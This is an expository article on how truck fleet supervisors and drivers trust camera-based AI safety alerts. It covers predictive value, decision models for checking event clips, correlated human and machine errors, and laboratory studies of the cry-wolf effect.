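# Operator trust in AI safety alerts and the effect of showing visual evidence with warnings

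## Safety alerts, and what it means to trust one

Operator trust in safety alerts is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It covers operators' attitudes towards a system that warns of danger, and what they do when a warning comes or does not come. Much of the research grew out of aviation and industrial plants, where operators have long worked with alarms that are sometimes wrong.

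Many trucking fleets now use cameras that face both the road and the driver, and software checks the video for tailgating, phone use, drowsiness and other hazards. When it detects one, it can give the driver an in-cab alert (a light, sound, vibration or spoken message). It can also save an event clip, a short video of the seconds around the detection, for a supervisor to watch later. Both the driver and the supervisor are operators here because each must act on an alert, but normally only the supervisor gets visual evidence with it. It is still unclear whether seeing that evidence makes a person's trust in the system more accurate or only stronger.

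### From the camera to the coaching session

When a truck driver picks up a phone, the camera's software recognises it, but nothing happens until the behaviour crosses a threshold. Motive, an American maker of truck cameras, sets the threshold for phone use at five seconds at 25 mph or more, according to its help page *Safety Events*. Samsara, a rival maker, lets each fleet choose whether an event reaches a supervisor after seven, nine (the default) or thirteen seconds of inattention. A truck at 55 mph covers some 400 feet in five seconds and more than 700 in nine.

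These numbers depend on settings and upload limits as well as danger. Samsara tells customers to raise the minimum speed if they want fewer events, and it caps uploads at 48 inattention events per driver per day. Audio alerts are a separate setting, which Samsara turns off by default for distraction detection. On Motive's cameras, a fleet can record an event without alerting the driver and, for some behaviours, alert the driver without recording an event. So a driver may first learn of a detection from a manager.

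The camera then uploads the event clip. Samsara's distraction clip lasts about five seconds and shows the moment of distraction, "not necessarily the in-cab alert", so a supervisor may see the lapse but not the driver's response to the warning. Earlier systems used the camera only as a recorder. When the carrier Swift began installing Lytx driver-facing cameras, Fortune (2015) reported that a swerve or hard brake would trigger a recording of the ten seconds before and after. In those systems, the video gave reviewers information that the motion sensor lacked. With a camera that detects phones, the reviewer sees the same images the software analyzed, including any bad angle or glare.

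Some vendors filter clips before supervisors see them. By Motive's account, its cloud software re-examines every event and assigns a confidence score. More than 80% of the validated events reach managers without human review, and a team of over 400 people checks the doubtful ones and removes false positives. Samsara offers a human review service to fleets of 500 vehicles or more. These checks happen after the in-cab alert has sounded, so they don't spare drivers false alarms, and the same detector can seem less accurate to drivers than to managers. However, Motive first runs each new model with in-cab alerts off until its precision reaches a target.

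Supervisors receive the clip with a record of speed, acceleration and pedal use. Samsara instructs them to watch the video, confirm that the system has named the right driver, correct the label if necessary, and then send the event to coaching or dismiss it. They can request one more minute of video. Samsara defines dismissal to mean that the event was invalid or the driver was not at fault, and dismissing an event removes it from the driver's safety score. According to Motive's *Dismiss a Safety Event*, an event that a manager dismisses after four weeks still counts in the score. Motive's drivers cannot dismiss events themselves, while Samsara's can ask for a manager to follow up if the fleet has enabled that option.

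After the supervisor upholds an event, the next step depends on the employer. Coaching usually means going through the event with the driver. For discipline, the *Sample Discipline Policy* from CVSE, British Columbia's commercial vehicle safety authority, covers violations in general and runs from a verbal warning for the first to termination for the fifth.

Since 7 July 2026, by contrast, EU law has required all new regular-production cars, vans, trucks and buses to warn a driver who looks away from the road for too long, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On*. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set the limit at 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and at 6 seconds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. They also confine the system's data to a closed loop, so the mandatory warning involves the driver but no supervisor, unless the fleet adds its own camera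 system.

### What each operator can check

Motive's forward-collision alert sounds once a truck has stayed unsafely close to the vehicle ahead for 1.5 seconds and the predicted response time is 2.2 seconds or less. Nobody can study a picture in that time. Even for less urgent alerts, looking at a screen takes the driver's eyes off the road. The US Department of Transportation's voluntary 2013 guidelines for built-in devices recommend that no task do so for more than two seconds at a time, or twelve in total. They also recommend disabling video entertainment and video calls unless the vehicle is in park. Drivers already have better evidence than any clip, because they can see the road through the windscreen and know what their own hands were doing.

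The supervisor has minutes to decide and can replay the clip and check the speed record, but was not in the cab. The driver may have glanced down because of a noise that the clip does not include. The consequences of error also differ. A driver who obeys a false in-cab alert is briefly distracted or, at worst, brakes unnecessarily. When a supervisor accepts a false alert, the driver, not the supervisor, gets a coaching session or a mark on the record. "Trust in the system" therefore covers two separate decisions, and evidence about one type of operator does not apply to the other without further argument.

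### Why most alerts can be false

An alert is a hit if there is danger and a false alarm if there is not. A miss is a danger that triggers no alert. The base rate is how often danger occurs in the situations monitored, and the predictive value is the share of alerts that are hits.

Take an invented detector that catches 95% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, on roads where one moment in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million moments it produces these counts:

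| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments | 950 hits | 50 misses | 1,000 |
| Safe moments | 19,980 false alarms | 979,020 correct silences | 999,000 |
| All moments | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alerts are true, a predictive value of about 4.5%, or one alert in 22. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

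predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The detector is still right in 98% of moments, because nearly all moments are safe and it nearly always stays silent during them. An advertised accuracy such as Motive's "up to 99%" therefore does not establish the predictive value.

A perfect hit rate would raise the predictive value only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%. The unchanged detector would also reach 32% if one moment in 100 were dangerous, for example among drivers at the end of a night shift. When the detector gives no alert, danger is present only about one time in 19,600.

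Laboratory experiments seldom reproduce these conditions. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), half of all items were faulty, and the better of two decision aids was right in 90% of its alerts. If only one item in 1,000 were faulty, an aid with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be right in fewer than 1% of its alerts.

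Designers know that false alarms are a nuisance but still set thresholds low to keep misses to a minimum, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach. Suppose a stricter setting of the invented detector catches 80% of dangers and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe moments. Predictive value triples to about 14%. Over the million moments, the stricter setting produces 14,985 fewer false alarms and 150 more misses, or roughly 100 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a miss can mean a death and a false alarm means a second's irritation, the low threshold is clearly better.

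That calculation assumes that people keep responding to alerts, but many false alarms make people respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. If drivers came to ignore half the alerts from the sensitive detector, they would respond to only 475 of its 950 hits. They would respond to all 800 hits from the stricter detector if they still heeded its alerts.

Some evidence goes against strict settings, however. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and an imperfect alert for traffic conflicts. A setting with four false alarms for every miss lowered compliance but improved accuracy and tracking performance compared with a neutral setting. The high base rate of conflicts limits how far this result generalises. About half of the aircraft were real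 conflicts, so even the alarm-prone alert, in its simple on-off form, was right about 72% of the time. A truck's alerts could have a far lower predictive value.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work still takes as its starting point, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In this account, experience and information form beliefs, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all interrupt this sequence. A driver may trust a collision alert completely but react too late, or distrust it but brake anyway because braking has little downside.

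Warning research distinguishes two behaviours, compliance (acting when an alert comes) and reliance (taking no precaution while the system is silent). Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and built an analysis of warning systems on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance. With the invented detector, a well-informed driver would rely on its silence almost completely but treat each alert as a reason to look up, not as proof of danger, so the two behaviours need separate terms.

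Wiczorek and Meyer measured attitude and behaviour separately. Eighty students judged from pictures of bars whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red or green cue. The students rated their trust by answering a single question on a five-point scale. To measure behaviour, the researchers calculated each student's criterion, the amount of evidence the student required before rejecting a product. They defined compliance as the drop in that criterion under a red cue and reliance as its rise under a green one, both relative to working alone.

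Students who trusted the aid more followed it more. But students followed the better aid too little, and they followed the poorer aid, which performed worse than they did, when they should have ignored it. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right raised trust and performance with the better aid but did not stop them from misusing the poorer one. Every student could see the picture throughout, so the experiment provides evidence about trust in the aid but cannot isolate the effect of seeing the evidence.

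Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches a system's real capability, so that it rises and falls with how often the system is right. Overtrust is more trust than the system's accuracy warrants, and distrust is less. They add two refinements that suit truck cameras well. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than the whole product. A camera may recognise phones well but drowsiness badly. Samsara warns that sunglasses, hats and dark cabs can make its distraction detection less accurate, so a supervisor with calibrated trust would believe a daytime clip more readily than one from a dark cab.

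A rise in reported trust is therefore not in itself a benefit. Suppose the invented detector produces 1,000 alerts, of which about 45 are true, and a supervisor upholds half of them regardless of which are true. A new display impresses the supervisor, who now upholds nine in ten, still regardless of which are true. The supervisor then upholds about 18 more true alerts and 382 more false ones, yet the display would look like a success on a trust questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. To measure that, a study must count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to safety managers who review clips every day.

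Calibration also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the idea suits well-defined problems and that researchers stretch it too far when they apply it to open-ended ones. Camera alerts involve both kinds of problem. A clear clip can settle whether a driver held a phone for five seconds, but often nobody can check whether the moment was dangerous. A supervisor may be right to confirm the behaviour and still be wrong to treat it as a hazard, so a study that scores alerts as "true" has to state whether it means that the behaviour occurred or that it was dangerous.

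### Three kinds of visual evidence

Visual evidence is an image or video that shows what triggered an alert. The phrase covers displays that could affect trust in quite different ways.

Most supervisors get an unedited clip, which lets them check a detection against what the camera recorded, within the limits of the frame and the few seconds saved. However carefully they watch, these clips are a biased sample, because the system saves one only when it detects something. Supervisors who watch every clip can learn a good deal about false alarms and so calibrate their compliance, but they learn nothing about misses and so cannot calibrate their reliance. Footage requested for another reason, such as after a crash, is one of the few ways to discover a miss.

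An annotated image has a box, highlight or label that the system added to show what it detected. The annotation may direct a hurried reviewer to the phone in the driver's hand. It also shows reviewers the system's conclusion before they have formed their own, so their agreement is no longer independent confirmation. Samsara's inbox similarly places behaviour labels and an AI-generated summary beside the video, and reviewers can correct the labels.

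A live display shows what the system is detecting as it happens, whether or not there is an alert. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots had a small traffic map with an icon for each aircraft and a ring marking the three-mile limit. The map's border changed colour for a visual alert. Pilots could compare an alert with the map, and could also notice a conflict when the alert was silent, which an event clip doesn't allow. The map sat in a corner of the screen, so checking it took attention away from the flying task. It used symbols rather than camera images, and all the pilots had it, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without it.

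## When a picture should change the response to an alert

Opening an event clip to check whether an alert was true is worth a supervisor's time only if the clip can change what the supervisor does next, and if that change is usually for the better. A small decision model illustrates when this is the case. Its numbers are invented, and a fleet would have to measure its own.

### The cost of looking first

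An operator can act on every alert, ignore every alert, or look at the picture first and act only if it looks real. Six quantities determine which policy is cheapest:

- *p*: the alert's predictive value
- *M*: the cost of ignoring a true alert
- *F*: the cost of acting on a false one
- *c*: the cost of looking
- *h*: the chance that a true alert's clip looks real
- *f*: the chance that a false alert's clip looks real

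If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost per alert is:

- always act: (1 − *p*)*F*
- always ignore: *pM*
- look first: *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

The last formula adds up the look itself, the true alerts that the operator wrongly dismisses, and the false alerts that still look real.

Let *p* = 0.3, *M* = 10, *F* = 2, *c* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.95. Always acting then costs 1.40 per alert and always ignoring costs 3.00. The cost of looking first depends on *f*, as these figures for 1,000 alerts show:

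| | *f* = 0.2 | *f* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts that look real | 285 | 285 |
| False alerts that look real | 140 | 560 |
| Chance that a real-looking alert is true | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Average cost of looking first | 0.73 | 1.57 |

Checking the clip roughly halves the loss when false alerts usually look false. If the detector makes mistakes that also fool people, the operator would do better to act on every alert without opening a clip. The two approaches break even at an *f* of about 0.68.

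A clip that looks real should therefore raise belief in the alert from 0.30 to 0.67 if *f* is 0.2, but only to 0.34 if *f* is 0.8. An operator who assumes *f* is 0.2 when it is 0.8 is overconfident by 33 percentage points. That operator would expect about 567 of the 845 clips that look real to come from true alerts, but only 285 do.

An operator who wrongly believes that false alerts rarely look real won't necessarily correct that belief by watching more clips. About 85% of the clips look real, so the operator would naturally conclude that the detector is excellent, with a predictive value of about 86%, when the actual value is 30%. Visual evidence could therefore lead even a careful operator who reviews every clip to trust the detector too much, unless they sometimes learn from another source whether an alert was real.

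Whether overconfidence leads to a worse decision depends on the stakes. Acting is the better choice once belief exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), which is one in six with these values. Both 0.34 and 0.67 exceed that threshold, so the overconfident operator does the same thing as a well-informed one. If acting means a formal warning on the driver's record, and *F* is 10, the threshold rises to one half. The overconfident supervisor then disciplines drivers on evidence that is wrong two times in three, though a clip that weak may still be enough to justify a conversation.

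The costs also differ between drivers and supervisors. Looking can save at most (1 − *p*)*F*, the whole cost of acting on false alerts. For a driver, *F* is often small and *c* high, so a picture on a dashboard screen will seldom be worth a glance. A supervisor can look safely, but most of *F* falls on the driver. If the supervisor bears only a tenth of it, upholding every alert without looking costs the supervisor 0.14, compared with 0.30 for a look, so the supervisor has no selfish reason to open the clip.

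Looking at the picture before responding is a form of cross-checking, which means using other information to judge whether an alert is true. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators who lose trust in an alarm may ignore it, which harms safety, or cross-check it every time, which harms productivity. In the model, *c* stands for this loss of productivity.

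The general approach dates back to at least 2004, when Meyer analysed how people ought to respond to warnings. In the same year, Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* modified meteorologists' cost–loss calculation to allow for people who comply less after false alarms. Operators follow such reasoning only in part. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey had 56 people run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that they could not check and whose predictive value ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants' responses followed the predictive value they perceived, and their stated trust did not explain the link. They answered more than 90% of alarms when the predictive value was 70% or 90%. At lower values, they answered roughly the share they thought were true, although someone minimising costs in the simple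 model would answer all of them or none. The experiment had no pictures, so it supports the role of *p* but did not test *h* or *f*.

### Why the detector's own footage is weak confirmation

Suppose a driver holds a dark wallet near one ear and the software flags a phone call. The same frames also look like a phone call to the supervisor. If shown safe moments at random, the supervisor might make that mistake once in fifty. But the safe clips in the inbox are there because the software classified them as phone use. If similar images mislead both software and people, the supervisor's error rate on these clips will be far higher.

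*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag on its own makes the disease 6.5% likely, and two flags make it 83.1% likely if the doctor and the system rely on separate evidence. If the system mainly summarises the X-ray the doctor has already read, its agreement adds almost nothing.

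People who don't notice that two sources share evidence count it twice, an error economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues prove that the net benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. When the advice overlaps enough with what the person already knows, the penalty exceeds the value, and even an informative signal makes decisions worse. In their model, extracting more from the same information leaves the overlap about the same, whereas adding a new sensor can reduce it. Their doctor forms a view before hearing from the AI, while a supervisor gets the alert first, but the double counting is the same in either order. The paper is mathematical and includes no tests on people, but *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that AI models with more information that people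 lacked gave larger improvements over people working alone.

However, a supervisor who sees the same footage as the system need not make all the same errors, and may recognise the wallet when the driver puts it in a pocket. Image recognition researchers measure this overlap in errors with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same images with how often that would happen by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to show that different neural networks agreed with each other even more than people did. On a newer set of images outside the models' usual range, *LAION-C* (2025) found an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models, where 1 would be complete agreement.

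Machine vision errors may be becoming more like human ones. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that some models trained on very large datasets made more human-like errors than standard models did, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that the errors of Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, were even closer to those of humans. A more accurate camera would produce fewer false alarms, but those that remained could be harder for a supervisor to spot.

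For now, a second check by a person seems to add more than one by another AI model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four AI models could detect synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. People's correctness had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.34 with any one model's, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between the models. If the same is true of driving footage, cloud software of the kind Motive uses to re-examine events could repeat many of the camera's mistakes that a human reviewer would catch.

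*f* can be high even when the detector's errors and the person's are only weakly correlated. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 2% of safe moments and that a person would also misjudge 2% of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors on safe moments gives an *f* of 0.31. If the picture is poor and the person would misjudge 10%, the same correlation gives 0.73. If the errors were independent, *f* would be 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Fleet managers can't infer *f* from a general finding that people and machines make different mistakes. To measure it, they have to show reviewers a sample of known false alerts.

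*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) provides real values for *h* and *f*. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues asked four radiologists to review mammograms on which a first reader, either software or another radiologist, had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The reviewers upheld 303 of 316 correct findings and 201 of 394 false ones, so *h* was 0.96 and *f* was 0.51. With the other numbers in the model unchanged, looking first would give a loss of 1.14, somewhat less than always acting, and a finding that looked real would have only a 0.45 probability of being real.

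Reviewers upheld 37% of the software's false marks on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), 54% of those on benign microcalcifications and 79% of those on benign masses. Checking the image would therefore help with the calcium deposits and hurt with the masses, even though the same detector marked them all. A truck camera could likewise have a low *f* for phones and a high one for drowsiness. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites other mammography research in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

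Sossavi and colleagues' sample had far more cancers than ordinary screening, and every reviewer saw both the mammogram and the boxes. The study therefore measured how often experts accept a false mark when they can see the mammogram, but not how often the same experts would have accepted one without it, or whether the boxes made them more credulous.

Independent evidence has to come from something the detector did not use. Phone records, a second camera at a different angle, or the driver's own account would qualify. The extra minute of video that Samsara's customers can request qualifies only in part, because it may show what the object was but comes from the same lens. A speed reading does not help confirm phone use if the software used it only to decide whether to raise an alert.

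### Pictures as a way to check

On the most favourable account, visual evidence lets a person verify an alert. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check the answer. In the paper's example, a person told only that a maze has an exit must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes only as long as tracing the route, while finding one may take a long search.

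Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 there was no such gain, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score had produced it without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved mazes. The three image-classification studies are among the other 24, and their explanations were similar example images or maps of the regions that influenced the AI. Such a map shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's answer, but not whether the answer was right.

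In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze studies with 731 online participants. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits, and accept wrong advice when checking isn't worth it. Participants chose among four exits with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. A highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong answers in large mazes but made no difference in small and medium ones, which people could solve without much help. Written directions, which are tedious to trace, worked less well than a drawn route. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

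In these experiments, though, every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so *f* was close to zero for anyone who checked carefully. The studies therefore varied the effort and reward of checking but did not test shared error. If *f* is 0.8 in the decision model, looking saves only 0.13 per alert compared with always acting, even when *c* is zero. Faster loading and better playback controls lower *c*, but they don't change how much a wallet looks like a phone.

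Fok and Weld recognise that an AI system can be wrong for a plausible reason, which in the model means a high *f*, or right for the wrong reason. For example, an alert may correctly report a phone but draw the box around a sunglasses case in the driver's other hand. A supervisor who rejects that alert lowers *h*. Checking can also be one-sided, since finding a blocked route does not prove that a maze has no exit. Similarly, if a clip shows no phone, there may still have been one below the frame.

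Another difficulty is that people often don't check. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with conversational AI, recorded only three attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions. The theory that people check when the benefit outweighs the effort can explain this, but only by supposing that the novices saw little benefit in checking. Unless researchers measure effort and benefit separately, almost any behaviour will fit the theory. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also prefer verification to explanation in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, but they want qualified experts to test the system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, which is more demanding than a user's glance at one case. A fleet would need a test of that sort to learn *p*, *h* and *f*.

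Research on text gives some idea of what makes an answer easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether the reasons that language models give help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models did not give more useful reasons, and rewording the reasons did not help. The two methods that worked added information, one by comparing several attempts at the same problem and the other by consulting an outside fact-check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that passages from a source document and AI-written explanations both made checking faster, but the explanations led people to miss more wrong answers. An unedited clip is closer to a source passage than to an explanation, while the reverse is true of the AI-generated summary beside it in Samsara's inbox. Neither study used video, so the comparison is only suggestive.

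### Pictures as persuasion

People may also believe a picture simply because it looks real. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) coined the title term for misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace this faith to the misconceptions that seeing is easy, that it is accurate, and that it takes in the whole scene.

The evidence comes largely from studies for the US Navy. Users preferred lifelike three-dimensional icons of ships and aircraft to abstract symbols, but identified the symbols better. In perspective views, people increasingly underestimated distances towards the back of the scene. Another study let users replay recent events at high speed. They expected this to help, but they did worse than with no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones. A table that listed important changes instead of replaying them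 improved response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses.

Two of these results apply fairly naturally to truck cameras. A supervisor who judges following distance from a clip must also estimate depth from a flat image, and a control-room reviewer who replays one event may overlook the next. Smallman and St. John did not test the larger claim that people believe an alert more because a picture comes with it. Their displays were mostly maps and symbols, and they measured preference and performance, not belief in warnings. In the decision model, naive realism would mean assuming a low *f* without measuring it.

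Researchers have raised the same worry about displays newer than those of 2005. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers designed most visual explanations of AI to increase trust, because they assumed users would be wary. Marai and colleagues now see users trusting AI too much. In 2025 one of their groups watched clinicians accept every prediction from a medical system with a visual interface, including some that the group knew to be wrong. But this is an anecdote from a viewpoint article, with no comparison group, and the clinicians might have trusted plain numbers just as much. Sossavi and colleagues' radiologists rejected 49% of the false marks they were shown, which is evidence against any strong version of the theory.

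### Marks that narrow attention

An annotation could change a decision by changing where the person looks, even if it doesn't make the alert seem more credible. People take in much less of a scene than they think. Smallman and St. John recount an experiment in which a stranger asked pedestrians for directions and was replaced by a different person while two men carried a door between them. Most of the pedestrians did not notice. A supervisor who has a few seconds to view an image with a bright box around the driver's hand may examine little besides the hand.

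Marking the detail with a box helps when the box is in the right place and the detail is small. It can also help expose a false alert, if a close look shows that the "phone" is a sandwich. The box does harm when the evidence against the alert is outside it, such as a side window showing that the truck is parked, or when the clip contains a second danger that the software did not mark. Seeing the mark early may also anchor the viewer's judgement, a risk that Fok and Weld mention for explanations in general.

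In the mammography study, the first reader had left a cancer unmarked in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of them. Narrowed attention could explain this, but so could the cancers being hard to find. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed a group that read the same mammograms without boxes.

### What each account predicts

The accounts can all be true of the same person on different days. They differ in what they predict when an operator sees a picture instead of receiving the alert alone:

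| Account | Response to true alerts | Response to false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | People accept them as often or more often | People accept fewer, if the error is visible and checking is cheap |
| Persuasion | People accept more | People accept more, by a similar amount |
| Narrowed attention | People accept more, and faster, if the mark is on the danger | People accept more if the contrary evidence is outside the mark, and fewer if the marked object is plainly harmless |

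All three allow for more acceptance of true alerts, so a trial that shows only true alerts cannot distinguish between them. A trial that reports only overall agreement with the system cannot either, because a rater who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a measure that gives equal weight to the system's right and wrong answers, and equal weight to cases the rater would have judged correctly and incorrectly without help. A rater who accepts everything therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

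Acceptance of false alerts is more informative, but it does not prove persuasion either. A conscientious supervisor who checks every clip will still accept 80% of false alerts if *f* is 0.8. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by showing the same clips, without marks, to people who do not know about the alert. If they also see a phone, the picture itself is misleading, but if they see a wallet, the alert or its presentation has swayed the supervisor.

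## Experiments on false alarms and on checking an alert

Most laboratory studies of alerts have varied how often the alerts are right, and some have also varied whether people can check them before acting. Few used camera images, but these studies show how operators treat unreliable alerts when they have no evidence to look at, and how much that changes when they have some.

### Alarms that nobody can check

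Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the usual reference for the cry-wolf effect. Two laboratory teams had measured the effect by 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when 39% of warnings were true but much more slowly when 25% were. In experiments by Bliss and colleagues, most people answered fewer alarms as the share of true alarms fell from 75% to 25%, while about one in ten answered either all of them or none.

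In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range of predictive values and the effect of access to evidence. Their four experiments involved 256 students, who did mental arithmetic to order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light indicated a faulty container and a green light a sound one. The students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass.

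The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so that the alarms' predictive value (the share that were correct) was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Each student worked at one of these levels, practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then saw a table of the system's true record. Their later behaviour therefore had little to do with not knowing how accurate the system was.

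In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 students in the groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 answered almost every one. Strategies differed much more among the 35 students in the groups where half or fewer were true. Sixteen ignored at least 90% of alarms, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 answered some and ignored the rest. The students who answered only some responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, 47% when 30% were true, and 66% when half were true.

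Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. Students gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so at a predictive value of 10%, a student who ignored every alarm would be right about nine in ten of them. Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic, and the groups with less accurate alarms completed more orders. But a student who ignored every alarm would also let through every fault the alarms detected. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in aircraft and power plants, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule that operators respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for collision-avoidance alerts.

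### Alarms that people can check

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check whether an alarm was true. They opened a menu, selected the container and looked at a coloured image of its heat distribution, which always showed its real condition. A check took about eight seconds, and they could not do arithmetic during it. In the third experiment the check took longer, and the fourth added another task.

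| Experiment | Students | Conditions | Students who ignored nearly all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 16 of 35 at predictive values of 50% or lower |
| 2 | 80 | Check of about 8 seconds | None of 32 at 10% or 30% |
| 3 | 60 | Check of about 14 seconds | 3 of 36 at 50% or lower |
| 4 | 60 | Check available, with a third task to do | 3 of 12 at 10% |

(The count for experiment 3 uses a threshold of 80% of alarms ignored, and the others use 90%.)

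The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared with the eight-second check. Checking was the most common response at every predictive value up to 70%, even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. At a predictive value of 90%, students mostly acted without checking and were right 87% of the time, slightly less often than if they had answered every alarm.

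Gérard and Manzey had already reported in 2010 that access to raw data could reduce the cry-wolf effect. However, checking takes time from other work. In the groups with predictive values of 50% or lower, students who could check alerts completed about 61 orders per session, compared with 75 for those who could not.

By a rough estimate based on points, checking alarms was clearly worthwhile at predictive values of 50% and 30% and about broke even at 10%, although Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking of very unreliable alarms "over-checking". Each order earned 1.5 points, so 14 fewer orders meant 21 fewer points over some 47 alarms, or about 0.45 points per alarm. A check gained 2 points at a predictive value of 50%, 1.2 at 30% and 0.4 at 10%, compared with the better of answering every alarm or ignoring every alarm. The estimate compares different groups of students.

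The scoring cannot explain why students checked so much less at 90%, because a check was worth 0.4 points there too. They seem to have been more willing to act on a false alarm than to ignore a true one, although both mistakes carried the same penalty. A supervisor with the same inclination would open the clips from a poor detector but approve a good detector's alerts without opening the clips. If the good detector's predictive value were 90%, one in ten of those approvals would be wrong.

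Lengthening the check to 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task, in which students opened and closed valves to replace coolant, had a larger effect. With this task added, the students ignored most alarms at a predictive value of 10% and acted on most without checking at 70%. Checking remained the most common response at 30% and 50%. For a safety manager, the number of other duties an operator has may therefore matter more than whether a clip takes 8 or 14 seconds to review.

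These results may apply only partly to event clips. The heat image always showed students who looked at it whether an alarm was true. In the terms of the decision model, every true alarm looked real and no false one did. Footage from the camera that raised the alert can mislead a supervisor, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove before people behave this way. They also did not compare the heat image with a number or a written report, so the benefit came from access to the truth and may not have depended on seeing a picture.

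Other features of the experiments probably made checking alerts look more effective than it is. The students in the second experiment could earn a bonus of up to €15, compared with €8 in the first, so the two groups differed in more than access to evidence. Still, the change in behaviour was so large that supervisors with a moderate workload would probably also check doubtful alerts instead of ignoring them, but that is no reason to expect them to be right 98% of the time.

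### Whether trust explains the response

A common theory holds that false alarms reduce trust in alarms, which leads people to ignore them. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in a 2010 experiment. Its participants match those in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment in number, sex split and mean age, so the two papers probably describe the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

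After practice, participants estimated the system's hits and errors, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate the predictive value each person perceived. Before the session that the researchers analysed, participants also marked how much they trusted the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. If perceived predictive value affected responses through trust, the link between the two should have weakened once the analysis took trust into account, but it did not.

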